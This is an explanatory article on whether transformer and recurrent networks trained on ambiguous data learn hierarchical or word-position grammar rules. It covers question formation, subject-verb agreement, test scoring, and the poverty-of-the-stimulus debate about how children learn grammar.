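# Syntactic versus word-position generalisation in transformer language models, and what in-context examples can change

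## What separates a rule based on syntax from a rule based on word position?

A syntactic (or hierarchical) rule depends on how the words in a sentence are grouped, with smaller groups inside larger ones, while a word-position (or linear) rule depends only on word order. Most rules of English grammar are syntactic. A verb agrees with its subject, for example, however many words stand between them. But in many sentences the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so a learner who saw only those sentences could just as well conclude that verbs agree with the nearest noun. To study how neural networks learn language, researchers train a network on sentences that fit both rules, then check which rule its answers follow on sentences where the two give different results. The method grew out of an old argument about how children learn grammar, and is now used mainly to study transformer language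 models, the kind of network behind current chatbots.

### Agreement: the subject or the nearest noun

Tense reinflection means changing a past-tense sentence into the present tense. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) gives the example "My zebra by the yaks swam". "Swam" has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so only the rest of the sentence can show whether the present-tense verb should be "swims" or "swim".

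The linear rule, AGREE-RECENT, makes the verb agree with the most recent noun. Anyone applying it from left to right needs to remember only whether the latest noun was singular or plural. In "My zebra by the yaks", this is singular after "zebra" but changes to plural after "yaks", so the rule incorrectly produces "My zebra by the yaks swim".

The hierarchical rule, AGREE-SUBJECT, makes the verb agree with its subject, and finding the subject requires grouping the words into phrases. "The yaks" is a noun phrase. Adding "by" makes a prepositional phrase, "by the yaks", which attaches to "zebra" and identifies which zebra is meant. Together, "my zebra by the yaks" is a larger noun phrase built around "zebra", and this is the subject. "Zebra" is singular, so the verb is "swims". Linguists call this grouping phrase structure and usually draw it as a tree. Although "yaks" is right next to the verb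 in the string of words, in the tree it is two phrases down inside the subject.

An attractor is a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", where agreement with the nearest noun, "donkey", would produce "plays".

If the sentence has one yak instead of several, as in "My zebra by the yak swam", both nouns are singular and both rules give "swims". This is an ambiguous example, because a correct answer doesn't show which rule the learner used. The version with "yaks" is a disambiguating example, because the two rules give different outputs for it.

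Applying AGREE-RECENT requires some knowledge of grammar, namely which words are nouns and which nouns are plural, but it doesn't require knowing how the words group into phrases.

### Questions: the main auxiliary or the first one

The other standard task is question formation, which turns a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does", "has" or "can") to the front. The test sentences use "does move" where ordinary English would use "moves". *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) explains that this lets researchers treat the task purely as moving a word that is already there.

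The linear rule, MOVE-FIRST, forms a question by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front. The hierarchical rule, MOVE-MAIN, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. One of Ahuja and colleagues' statements is "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait". Its first auxiliary is "does", which is also the auxiliary of the main clause. The other auxiliary, "do", is in "that do wait", a relative clause, meaning a clause attached to a noun to describe it. Both rules therefore produce "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?", so the example is ambiguous between them.

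The two rules produce different questions when the relative clause modifies the subject. In "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the first auxiliary is "doesn't", and fronting it gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" MOVE-MAIN requires recognising "who doesn't sing" as part of the subject and fronting the remaining auxiliary, "does", which gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

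A clause that comes between a subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing", is centre-embedded. The clause "that do wait" is right-branching, because it comes at the end of its sentence and doesn't separate a subject from its verb. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) point out in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that related words in right-branching sentences also tend to be close together, so word order alone is enough to connect a subject with its verb.

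### Where a preference can come from

No finite set of examples settles which rule produced it. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up word. Someone shows you a blue triangle and calls it a "blick", which could mean either "triangle" or "blue thing". A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another when the examples fit both. A bias can rule out a generalisation altogether or merely make it less likely.

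In a neural network, the bias can come from several places. The network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training sets through many small corrections. A transformer is a type of network that takes in a sequence of words (strictly, words and pieces of words) and their positions, but no syntax tree. Its central operation is attention, which repeatedly updates the network's internal representation of each word by mixing in the representations of other words, in proportions computed from the words themselves. When the network has to choose between "swims" and "swim", attention can draw on "zebra" as easily as on "yaks", so the design allows either rule without imposing one.

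A language model learns by predicting words from the words around them, most often each next word from those before it. Researchers give it examples of a task in three main ways:

- They can train a network from scratch, starting from random weights, on the task's examples alone.
- They can take a network that has already gone through pre-training, which is training on a large general collection of text, and continue training the same weights on the task. This further training is fine-tuning.
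- They can leave the weights alone and put a few worked input-output pairs, called exemplars, into the prompt, followed by a new input for the model to complete. Performing a task this way is in-context learning.

A network trained from scratch can get its preference for one rule over the other only from its design, its training procedure and the task data, whereas a pre-trained model also brings what it learned in pre-training. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds that a model may represent a grammatical feature well and still not rely on it when it generalises. The paper therefore first uses unambiguous examples to check that a model can learn each of the two competing features, then tests which one it prefers.

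### The shared test design

Ahuja and colleagues describe a method that nearly all of this research follows. The training examples are ambiguous, meaning that both rules give the right answer for every one. Researchers then test the network on two sets of sentences. The in-distribution test uses new sentences of the same ambiguous kind and shows whether the network has learned the task at all. The generalisation test uses sentences for which only the hierarchical rule gives the right answer. Ahuja and colleagues' question-formation data has 100,000 training examples, 1,000 in-distribution test sentences and 10,000 generalisation sentences.

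In half of those training examples, a marker in the input signals that the network should copy the statement instead of turning it into a question. Some of these statements have a relative clause on the subject, such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The training data therefore includes sentences of this kind, but never shows one turned into a question. Without the copying examples, the network might fail the generalisation test only because this kind of sentence was unfamiliar.

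Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, put the design into set notation. Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input sentence and its correct output. Write s(x) = 1 if the syntactic rule gives the correct output for x, and p(x) = 1 if the positional rule does; a 0 means that the rule gets x wrong. Then:

S_train = {(x, y) | s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 1}

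S_test-id = {(x, y) | s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 1}

S_test-ood = {(x, y) | s(x) = 1 and p(x) = 0}

"Id" stands for in-distribution and "ood" for out-of-distribution. The ood set tests generalisation. The first two sets have the same definition but contain different sentences. In their experiments, the prompt contains at most eight exemplars from S_train, followed by one test input.

Training a model only on ambiguous examples shows which rule it infers when both rules fit. To test whether it will give up that rule, researchers have to include some examples that fit only the other one. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of an ambiguous training set with examples that fit only the linguistic rule. Two models can follow a surface rule equally consistently after ambiguous training, yet one may need far fewer of these examples to switch to the linguistic rule.

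### How to read the scores

The answer key for the generalisation test follows the hierarchical rule, so a network that always applies that rule scores 100% and one that always applies the linear rule scores 0%. The score is hard to interpret without the in-distribution accuracy, because a network that never learned to form questions will also fail the generalisation test.

Even with good in-distribution accuracy, a score of 0% does not prove that a network follows the linear rule. A network that can write any word it knows could start its question with a word other than the two auxiliaries. Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, therefore count separately how often the output matches MOVE-FIRST. If the hierarchical and linear shares add up to about 100%, few outputs fit neither rule.

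Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. If a group of networks averages 50%, each network might apply the hierarchical rule to half of the sentences, or half of the networks might always apply it and the other half never. Qin and colleagues add two more possibilities. A network's generalisation accuracy can swing up and down during training, so that its final score depends on when training stopped. A network can also memorise how to treat the sentence structures it has seen, and then handle those correctly while failing on others. Interpreting a middling average therefore requires checking the individual runs and which sentences each one gets right.

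The meaning of a score also depends on the form of the test. Some studies compare the probabilities that a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, such as "swims" and "swim" after "my zebra by the yaks", instead of asking it to produce a sentence. On such a test, random guessing would score 50%, while always agreeing with the nearest noun would still score 0%. Warstadt and colleagues use a scale from −1 (always the surface rule) to 1 (always the linguistic rule), on which 0 shows no preference. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report the objection that comparing probabilities holds models to a lower standard than people, who can judge a sentence without seeing an ungrammatical version beside it.

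### Why studies score a single word

When a network writes out the whole sentence, most studies check only the first word of a question or the main verb in tense reinflection, because networks often make errors unrelated to the rule being tested. McCoy and colleagues found that most of their networks rarely produced the exact sentence that either rule predicts, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that should turn "the child did learn" into a question but writes "did the baby learn", where the noun is wrong but the mistake has nothing to do with which auxiliary to move.

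The first word of the question is the auxiliary that moved, so it identifies the rule as long as the two auxiliaries differ. McCoy and colleagues left out sentences in which they were the same. They also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, since a network could have picked the right one just by matching it to the subject's number. In tense reinflection the main verb does the same job: "swims" fits AGREE-SUBJECT and "swim" fits AGREE-RECENT, whatever else goes wrong. (For their prompted models, Mueller and colleagues were stricter and required every verb in the output to be right.)

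This lenient first-word score checks only half of the operation. Forming a question requires putting the auxiliary at the front and removing it from its original position. From "The dog who has seen a boy did try", a network might produce "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?" and get full credit for its first word despite keeping the second "did". In one experiment, Yedetore and colleagues addressed this by giving models six versions of each question, which combined two choices of auxiliary to put in front with three choices of what to delete (the first auxiliary, the main one, or neither).

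### Other rules that fit some of the data

More than one rule can be called "linear". Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, list three candidate rules for turning the statement "The president who can smile will lead those who would sing" into a question. MOVE-MAIN fronts "will", MOVE-FIRST fronts "can", and MOVE-LAST fronts "would". MOVE-LAST would score perfectly on sentences like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the last auxiliary is also the main one. Sentences such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" in the training data rule it out, because fronting the last auxiliary, "do", gives the wrong question. A training set that is ambiguous only between the rules its designers had in mind can still provide evidence against other rules.

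Similarly, a rule that makes the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence also gives "swims" for "My zebra by the yaks swam". A correct verb there is evidence against AGREE-RECENT, but it does not show that the network has identified a subject.

A network that relies on the nearest noun can misread a sentence in more than one way. Petty and Frank also had networks identify who does what in sentences such as "The boy by the king sees himself". A network could take the nearest noun, the king, as the one who sees. It could instead correctly identify the boy as the one who sees, but take "himself" to mean the king. Both errors come from rules based on word position, but only the rule for "himself" fits the networks' training examples.

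Warstadt and colleagues use a wider range of features, contrasting five surface features with linguistic ones. Two of the surface features concern position, namely whether the first word is "the" and whether "the" comes before "a". The other three are the sentence's length, whether it contains "the", and whether it is capitalised like a title.

Some shortcuts depend on particular words, not on syntax or word position. Mueller and colleagues noticed one in the errors of prompted models. They call it MOVE-AFFIRMATIVE, and it moves whichever auxiliary is not negated to the front of the sentence. Two of their sentences show how it relates to the named rules.

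| Statement | MOVE-MAIN | MOVE-FIRST | MOVE-AFFIRMATIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unicorn that hasn't entertained the newts has observed the yak. | Has | Hasn't | Has |
| The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak. | Hasn't | Has | Has |

A model that always used MOVE-AFFIRMATIVE would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of sentence. To detect this shortcut, one has to sort the answers by which auxiliary was negative, because counting MOVE-FIRST answers separately would only show that they make up the other 50%. The examples in the prompt cannot have taught the shortcut, because half of their verbs are negative and the shortcut does not fit them.

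Yedetore and colleagues found a related pattern. For some pairs of auxiliaries, their networks usually began the question with the same auxiliary, whether it was in the main clause or the relative clause. They conclude that a high score on their tests is necessary but not sufficient for human-like learning, since a network might achieve it through a shallow shortcut that the test sentences don't rule out. McCoy and colleagues tested both question formation and agreement partly for this reason. A network that follows the hierarchical rule for questions but not for agreement is probably responding to something particular about the question data, so they count only a preference that holds across both tasks as evidence of a general hierarchical bias.

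## What is the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, and how well do its premises hold?

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that children come to know things about their language that they could not have learned from the sentences they hear, so they must contribute something of their own. The linguist Noam Chomsky named the argument in *Rules and Representations* (1980), but he had been using question formation to make the point for years. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, trace the example to his *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) and find the fuller case for innate knowledge in his *Problems of Knowledge and Freedom* (1971).

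### The premises

One of Chomsky's 1971 examples, "The dog in the corner is hungry", has only one auxiliary, so its question fits both MOVE-FIRST and MOVE-MAIN. For "The dog that is in the corner is hungry", MOVE-MAIN gives "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" and MOVE-FIRST gives "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?" The argument then runs as follows:

1. Nearly all the questions that children hear fit several rules.
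2. Questions that would decide between the rules are too rare for every child to learn from them.
3. All children settle on the hierarchical rule anyway.
4. Children must therefore have a bias towards that rule.

Few people dispute the first premise. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, point out that simple questions also fit MOVE-LAST, or even a rule that fronts whichever auxiliary is in a prime-numbered position. A learner with no prior preferences would have to rule out all of these, which is harder than choosing between two.

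Chomsky stated the second and third premises very strongly. In a debate published in 1980, he said that a person might go through much or all of life without meeting the relevant evidence and would still "unerringly employ" the hierarchical rule the first time they needed it.

### Two conclusions of different strength

The four steps above support only a weak conclusion, that children have some bias. This is hard to deny, since examples that fit two rules equally well cannot determine which one a child learns. The strong conclusion is that the bias is innate and specific to language. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) formalises this version of the argument. The strong conclusion requires a further premise, that a learner with only general-purpose abilities would not arrive at the hierarchical rule from the same input.

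Berwick, Pietroski, Chomsky and colleagues (2011) defend the argument in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*. They list four things that shape what a child ends up knowing: innate factors specific to language, innate factors that serve all kinds of learning, outside stimuli, and natural law. A general preference for simple explanations, for instance, would be innate but not specific to language. If it were enough to lead children to the hierarchical rule, the weak conclusion would be true and the strong one false.

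Pullum and Scholz's reconstruction reaches the strong conclusion by assuming that children either draw on inborn information about language or generalise from experience by the methods they use for everything else. Pullum and Scholz say this dichotomy may be false but grant it for the sake of argument. They also set aside the platitude that humans, unlike frogs, have some predisposition to learn language, and focus on whether that predisposition includes contingent facts about languages.

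### Kinds of evidence

Yang and colleagues classify the evidence available to a learner in two ways. Positive evidence indicates that a form is grammatical, and negative evidence that it is not. Direct evidence concerns the construction the child is learning, while indirect evidence comes from related constructions or from patterns of use. For question formation, this gives four possibilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
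|---|---|---|
| Direct | The child hears "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" | An adult corrects "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?" |
| Indirect | The child hears "the dog that is in the corner" used as a unit in other sentences | The child notices that nobody asks questions the way MOVE-FIRST would |

The second premise is about direct positive evidence. Both sides of the debate generally assume that children get little or no direct negative evidence. Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, add that children normally seem to ignore the corrections adults do offer.

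Direct positive evidence has a limitation of its own, which Pullum and Scholz credit to the linguist Robert Freidin. Hearing "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" tells a child that this question is grammatical, but not that the MOVE-FIRST version is ungrammatical. The child could conclude that either auxiliary may move. Crain and Nakayama describe this as a problem of unlearning: a child who had already adopted MOVE-FIRST might add MOVE-MAIN to it and go on making mistakes. In their view children avoid the problem by never considering MOVE-FIRST at all. (A network that learns by predicting the next word is in a better position, because making one word more probable makes the alternatives less so.)

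Indirect positive evidence may be more plentiful. Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery (2020), in *Teaching the unlearnable*, propose that children learn sentence templates with slots. A child learns the template "Is [thing] [action]ing?" from questions such as "Is the bird cleaning?", and the template "the [thing] who's [property]" from phrases such as "the bird who's big". A phrase built from the second template names a thing, so it can fill the [thing] slot in the first, and the child can ask "Is the crocodile who's hot eating?" without having heard any question like it. A child who learned this way would not have to choose between two rules for moving auxiliaries.

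Recordings of adults talking to twelve children aged two to three contained about 1,300 questions of the form "Is X Ying?" but only 17 noun phrases of the form "the X that's Ying" or "the X who's Ying". The second count would be much higher if children treat phrases such as "the one that you like" as similar.

Their attempt to test the proposal was mostly unsuccessful. Over five sessions they trained 61 children, aged four to six, on simple questions and phrases like "the bird who's sad", while another 61 practised the same questions and phrases like "the sad bird". Afterwards the two groups were about equally good at producing new complex questions, although the first group doubled the auxiliary less often and did better on the first test item. Many of the children could probably form such questions before the training, but there was no pretest to confirm this.

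### How rare are the disambiguating questions?

Chomsky gave no counts for the second premise, so Pullum and Scholz searched the *Wall Street Journal* and found several disambiguating examples in the first 500 questions. The 180th question was "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" The first auxiliary in the corresponding statement is "am", so MOVE-FIRST would have begun the question with "Am".

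They also counted wh-questions, which begin with a word such as "where" or "how", because these move an auxiliary to the front too. In one recorded session with Nina, a girl just over two, adults asked three qualifying questions, including "Where's the little blue crib that was in the house before?" MOVE-FIRST would have produced "Where was the little blue crib that in the house before is?"

Pullum and Scholz estimated from their searches that at least 1% of the questions in a typical corpus are disambiguating. To estimate how many of these a child hears, they used Betty Hart and Todd Risley's study of how families talk to young children. The study's lowest estimate was 10 million words heard by the age of three, for children in families on welfare. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances. About 30% of what parents said was questions, so a child would hear 750,000 questions,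 about 7,500 of them disambiguating. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, a child would hear 750 disambiguating questions.

Legate and Yang replied that newspapers are a poor guide to what toddlers hear, and that the Nina session happened to have more of these questions than any of the other 55. They counted all of Nina's sessions and those of a boy called Adam:

| Child | Adult sentences | Questions | Disambiguating yes/no questions | Disambiguating wh-questions | Disambiguating share of questions |
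|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 20,651 | 0 | 14 | 0.068% |
| Adam | 20,372 | 8,889 | 0 | 4 | 0.045% |

These shares are about 15 to 20 times lower than Pullum and Scholz's 1%. But a child who hears 750,000 questions by the age of three would still hear about 500 disambiguating ones at Nina's rate, or about 340 at Adam's.

To judge whether children hear enough disambiguating questions, Legate and Yang compare question formation with the rule that English sentences need subjects, which children learn at about the same age. English-speaking children often leave out subjects until they are about three. According to a common analysis, they learn the rule from sentences with an empty "there", such as "there is a cat". Legate and Yang found 140 of these in a sample of 11,214 adult sentences, or about 1.2%. They argue that if children make two either/or choices at about the same age,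 the evidence for each should be about equally frequent. Disambiguating questions make up only 0.03% of all the sentences addressed to Nina, so they are 40 times rarer than sentences with an empty "there".

This benchmark is informative, but some of its assumptions are doubtful. It treats each choice as depending on a single type of sentence, so it leaves out indirect evidence. It also assumes that children have mastered the question rule by three years and two months, the age of the youngest child in Crain and Nakayama's experiment, but the younger half of those children got most of their questions wrong. If children master the rule later than Legate and Yang suppose, they have more time to collect examples, and the comparison with subjects is no longer between two things learned at the same age.

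How much evidence children hear also depends on which sentences count. Disambiguating yes/no questions are almost absent. Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery report that Brian MacWhinney found only one in about three million utterances addressed to children. But MacWhinney also noted hundreds of wh-questions like "Where is the dog that you like?" in the same collection. Legate and Yang accept that wh-questions are probably informative, though they doubt some of them, because a child might take "what" as the subject of "What's that you're drawing?", in which case no auxiliary has moved past anything. Pullum and Scholz would also count sentences such as "If you don't need this, can I have it?", where the first auxiliary is "don't". Legate and Yang reply that children can hear where a new clause begins, and that the Nina transcripts have only ten such sentences.

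Chomsky claimed that a person could go through life without encountering the evidence. This is wrong if wh-questions count as evidence, but if only yes/no questions count, it is close to right for toddlers. Nobody in this debate has an independent measure of how many examples a child needs.

### What children do when asked

The third premise is hard to check by listening to everyday speech. Pullum and Scholz observe that if people hardly ever need to ask a disambiguating question, someone who had learned MOVE-FIRST could go unnoticed for years. Crain and Nakayama therefore prompted thirty children, aged from three years and two months to five years and eleven months, to put such questions to a doll of Jabba the Hutt. An experimenter would say "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy", and the child had to turn this into a yes/no question. All six test sentences had a relative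 clause on the subject.

The children gave 168 answers, of which 67 were ungrammatical. The younger half of the group got 62% wrong and the older half 20%. In 39 of the errors the child used an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" In another 15 the child started again partway through, as in "Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?" The remaining 13 were of other kinds. No child produced the error that MOVE-FIRST predicts, "Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

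This is good evidence that none of the children consistently applied MOVE-FIRST in full. The doubled auxiliaries are harder to interpret because both auxiliaries were "is" in five of the six sentences, so the "is" at the front could have been a copy of either one. Crain and Nakayama attribute the doubling to the effort of producing long sentences. The two age groups had trouble with the same sentences, and in a follow-up with sixteen children, 66% of the answers were correct when the relative clause was short and 45% when it was long.

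In *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) ran two more experiments in which children had to produce complex questions. Some children occasionally made the error that Crain and Nakayama had not seen. The pattern of doubling errors suggested that the children were sensitive to which words tend to occur together in the speech around them. Children aged six to seven were only about 65% accurate. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine conclude that the data do not support an innate constraint, and that children may learn to form questions hierarchically from input that is itself hierarchically structured.

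Occasional errors refute "unerringly", but they only slightly weaken a milder version of the third premise. Children might still prefer the hierarchical rule and sometimes slip, and adults do end up with it. The sensitivity to word combinations is a bigger problem for the argument, because it offers another explanation for why the MOVE-FIRST error is so rare. "Is the boy who smoking is crazy?" contains the pair "who smoking", which English speakers almost never say, so a child could avoid the sentence without having any rule about main clauses.

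### How far pairs of words can go

Reali and Christiansen (2005) tested this idea with a bigram model, which knows nothing about a language except how often one word follows another. Berwick and colleagues give an account of the work. The model takes its counts from speech addressed to children and estimates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words:

P(w₁ … wₙ) ≈ P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)

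Here P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability that the next word is w₂ when the current word is w₁. Given a grammatical question and its ungrammatical counterpart, the model chooses the more probable one. It chose correctly for 96 of 100 pairs, even though it does not represent phrases, rules or main clauses. This looked like a serious challenge to the strong conclusion, because counting word pairs is a very general ability.

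Kam and colleagues (2008) then looked into why it worked. With slightly different training data and different test sentences they got 87%, and they traced the success to a coincidence of English. One of the pairs was "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" Both versions are identical up to "who", so those probabilities cancel out and the choice comes down to two short products:

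Grammatical: P(is | who) × P(crying | is) × P(hurt | crying)

Ungrammatical: P(crying | who) × P(is | crying) × P(hurt | is)

The first product is larger because "who is" is so common, mainly in questions like "Who is that?", where "who" is a question word and does not introduce a relative clause. The model treats both uses as the same word, which improves its performance. When Kam and colleagues gave "who" and "that" a separate label in relative clauses, performance dropped. It also fell sharply on sentences that lacked a helpful word pair like "who is".

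In one of Crain and Nakayama's test sentences, "The ball that the girl is sitting on is big", the auxiliary in the relative clause comes after "girl", so neither version of the question contains "that is" or "who is". The bigram model therefore has to rely on its counts for "girl is" and "on big", whereas a learner with the hierarchical rule would treat this sentence like any other. Reali and Christiansen also tried a model that counts three-word sequences, and its performance degraded too when Berwick and colleagues relabelled "who" and "that".

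Kam and colleagues defend the model by speculating that children may benefit from the two uses of "who" sounding the same, since they could apply what they know about one to the other. The bigram result does establish that a learner can prefer the right question without having learned MOVE-MAIN.

### Comparing whole grammars

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) tried a different kind of general learner, one that can represent phrases but does not have to. Instead of scoring sentences, it scores entire grammars with Bayes' rule:

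P(G | D) ∝ P(G) × P(D | G)

G is a grammar and D is the set of sentences heard. The prior probability, P(G), is higher for grammars that take fewer symbols to write down. The likelihood, P(D | G), is the probability that the grammar would produce the sentences in D. A very short grammar has a high prior, but it may allow many sentences that nobody says, which leaves less probability for the ones people do say. A grammar that lists every sentence individually fits the data closely but is very long, so its prior is low.

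They compared three types of grammar on speech addressed to children, with each word replaced by its part of speech. The first was a memorised list of sentences. The second was a regular grammar, which builds a sentence by adding one word after another. The third was a context-free grammar, which has rules for phrases and can reuse them in different places, so the same rules can produce a noun phrase as a subject or an object.

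The best context-free grammar scored highest and could also analyse yes/no questions with an auxiliary inside the subject, although the training data had none. Perfors and colleagues conclude that a child could infer that language has hierarchical phrase structure from ordinary input, using abilities that are not specific to language. The child in this account is still biased towards short grammars and has context-free grammars among the options from the start. Neither assumption concerns how English or any other language forms questions, so the result, if it carries over to children, supports the weak conclusion without supporting the strong one. Ahuja and colleagues later applied the same kind of comparison to the training data of transformers, and other researchers have replaced the Bayesian learner with neural networks trained on about as much language as a child hears.

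Berwick and colleagues object to this result because a learner can know that sentences have phrase structure without having rules that use it. For example, a learner could assign a correct tree to "The dog that is in the corner is hungry" and still form the question by fronting the first auxiliary. Perfors and colleagues had assumed that once a learner has inferred the phrases, any reasonable way of learning rules over them would give hierarchical rules. Berwick and colleagues reply that limiting the learner to "reasonable" methods tacitly assumes the constraint that the argument is about.

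Berwick and colleagues also ask for an explanation of what questions mean. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It cannot mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?", although that would be a sensible question. Every competent speaker knows this, but a grammar that only classifies strings as possible or impossible does not account for it. Perfors and colleagues had a narrower aim, as Berwick and colleagues acknowledge, but the gap matters for question formation. The grammars in the Perfors study contain no rule that relates a question to its statement, so the study did not compare MOVE-FIRST with MOVE-MAIN.

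Berwick and colleagues describe an experiment that would add either hierarchical or non-hierarchical question rules to both the regular and the context-free grammars, and let the Bayesian learner choose among the four combinations. They do not predict which one it would choose. A general rule for questions would make a grammar shorter and so raise its prior probability, but it could also generate many sentences that never occur, which would lower the likelihood.

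## Which rule does a transformer learn when trained from scratch?

A transformer trained from scratch on ambiguous examples can learn either the linear rule or the hierarchical one. In the first experiments, it almost always learned the linear rule. Later experiments trained the network for much longer and had it predict the input sentence as well as the output, and most of those training runs produced the hierarchical rule. The test design comes from work on an older kind of network.

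### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, updating its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has read so far. McCoy and colleagues used these networks in pairs. The encoder read the statement, and the decoder started from the encoder's final hidden state and wrote the output word by word.

They compared three designs for the update step: the simple recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM. (The last two have gates, which control how much old information the network keeps.) They combined each design with three kinds of attention, which here means letting the decoder look back at the encoder's earlier hidden states. Some networks had none. With location-based attention, the decoder chooses where to look without checking what is there, and with content-based attention it does check. They trained 100 copies of each combination from different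 random starting points. These are the median first-word accuracies on the generalisation test for question formation:

| Network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | did not learn the task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

These design choices changed which rule the networks followed, although none has an obvious connection to syntax. The choices also interacted. For example, switching from location-based to content-based attention moved the simple recurrent network towards MOVE-MAIN but the GRU towards MOVE-FIRST.

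McCoy and colleagues traced part of the gap between the GRU and the LSTM to the range of values each can store. A GRU keeps its hidden state between −1 and 1, while an LSTM also has a cell state with no such limit. Unlimited values make it easier to count words and so track their positions. Adding the limit to the LSTM with location-based attention raised its score from 0.05 to 0.43, and removing it from the corresponding GRU lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.54.

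Scores also varied by chance. Copies of the simple recurrent network with content-based attention differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples, but they scored anywhere from 0.17 to 0.90, so a single training run is weak evidence about a design.

On tense reinflection, every recurrent network that learned the task scored between 0.00 and 0.04, and the GRU that had reached 0.78 on questions scored 0.00. So none of these networks meets McCoy and colleagues' two-task standard for a hierarchical bias. Their earlier paper, *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018), also found only limited hierarchical generalisation in recurrent networks. According to Ahuja and colleagues, it found that attention and training data with extra cues to syntax both helped.

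### Networks that follow a given tree

One design, the Tree-GRU, did pass on both tasks. Its encoder follows the sentence's syntax tree instead of its word order. It combines the vectors for "my" and "yak" into a vector for "my yak", then combines that with its neighbour in the tree, and so on until one vector stands for the whole sentence. A tree-based decoder reverses the process, splitting the vector into smaller phrases until it reaches words. McCoy and colleagues gave these networks the correct tree for both input and output. The median score was 0.99 on question formation and 0.94 on tense reinflection. The networks also got every word right in 69% of the generalisation questions, while all the other designs were close to zero.

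A Tree-GRU given the correct tree has two advantages over an ordinary GRU, since its computation follows a tree and that tree is correct. To test these advantages separately, McCoy and colleagues gave some Tree-GRUs the same right-branching tree for every sentence, and gave some ordinary GRUs the correct tree as brackets in the text.

| Network (no attention) | Question formation | Tense reinflection |
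|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRU | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary GRU, correct tree as brackets | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Tree-GRU, right-branching trees | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree-GRU, correct trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Neither advantage was enough alone. Another design, the ON-LSTM, builds an approximate tree as it processes its input, without being given the correct one. It scored 0.05 on both tasks.

A Tree-GRU can learn a linear rule, not only a hierarchical one. McCoy and colleagues showed this by adding disambiguating examples to the training data, some favouring the hierarchical rule and others the linear one. Tree-based and ordinary GRUs both learned whichever question rule the examples supported, with 100% first-word accuracy. For agreement, the tree-based networks reached 99% on either rule and the ordinary ones 91%. The tree-based design therefore creates a preference between rules that fit the data equally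 well, but training examples can override it.

They also tested whether evidence about one construction carries over to another by training GRUs on both tasks at once, with disambiguating examples for only one. The score on the ambiguous task rose only from 0.01 to 0.09 for questions and from 0.04 to 0.17 for tense reinflection. After they added auxiliaries to the tense sentences, the tense reinflection score rose to 0.99. They doubt that this was real transfer, because the question data happened to contain sentences to copy, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", which are direct evidence that the verb agrees with its subject.

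McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner may need built-in syntactic structure to generalise as humans do, at least when it learns from text alone. Their experiments did not include transformers.

### The first transformers

Petty and Frank trained small transformers on four tasks, with ten copies for each task, and compared them with GRUs and LSTMs. The transformers had three layers (rounds of attention and further processing) and, like McCoy's recurrent networks, an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output.

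All the networks learned question formation, getting at least 95% of whole sentences right on the in-distribution test. On the generalisation test, the transformers' median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, the lowest of any design, and it hardly varied between copies. The GRU with one form of content-based attention had a median of 32.9%. The transformers and the recurrent networks also generalised linearly on tense reinflection.

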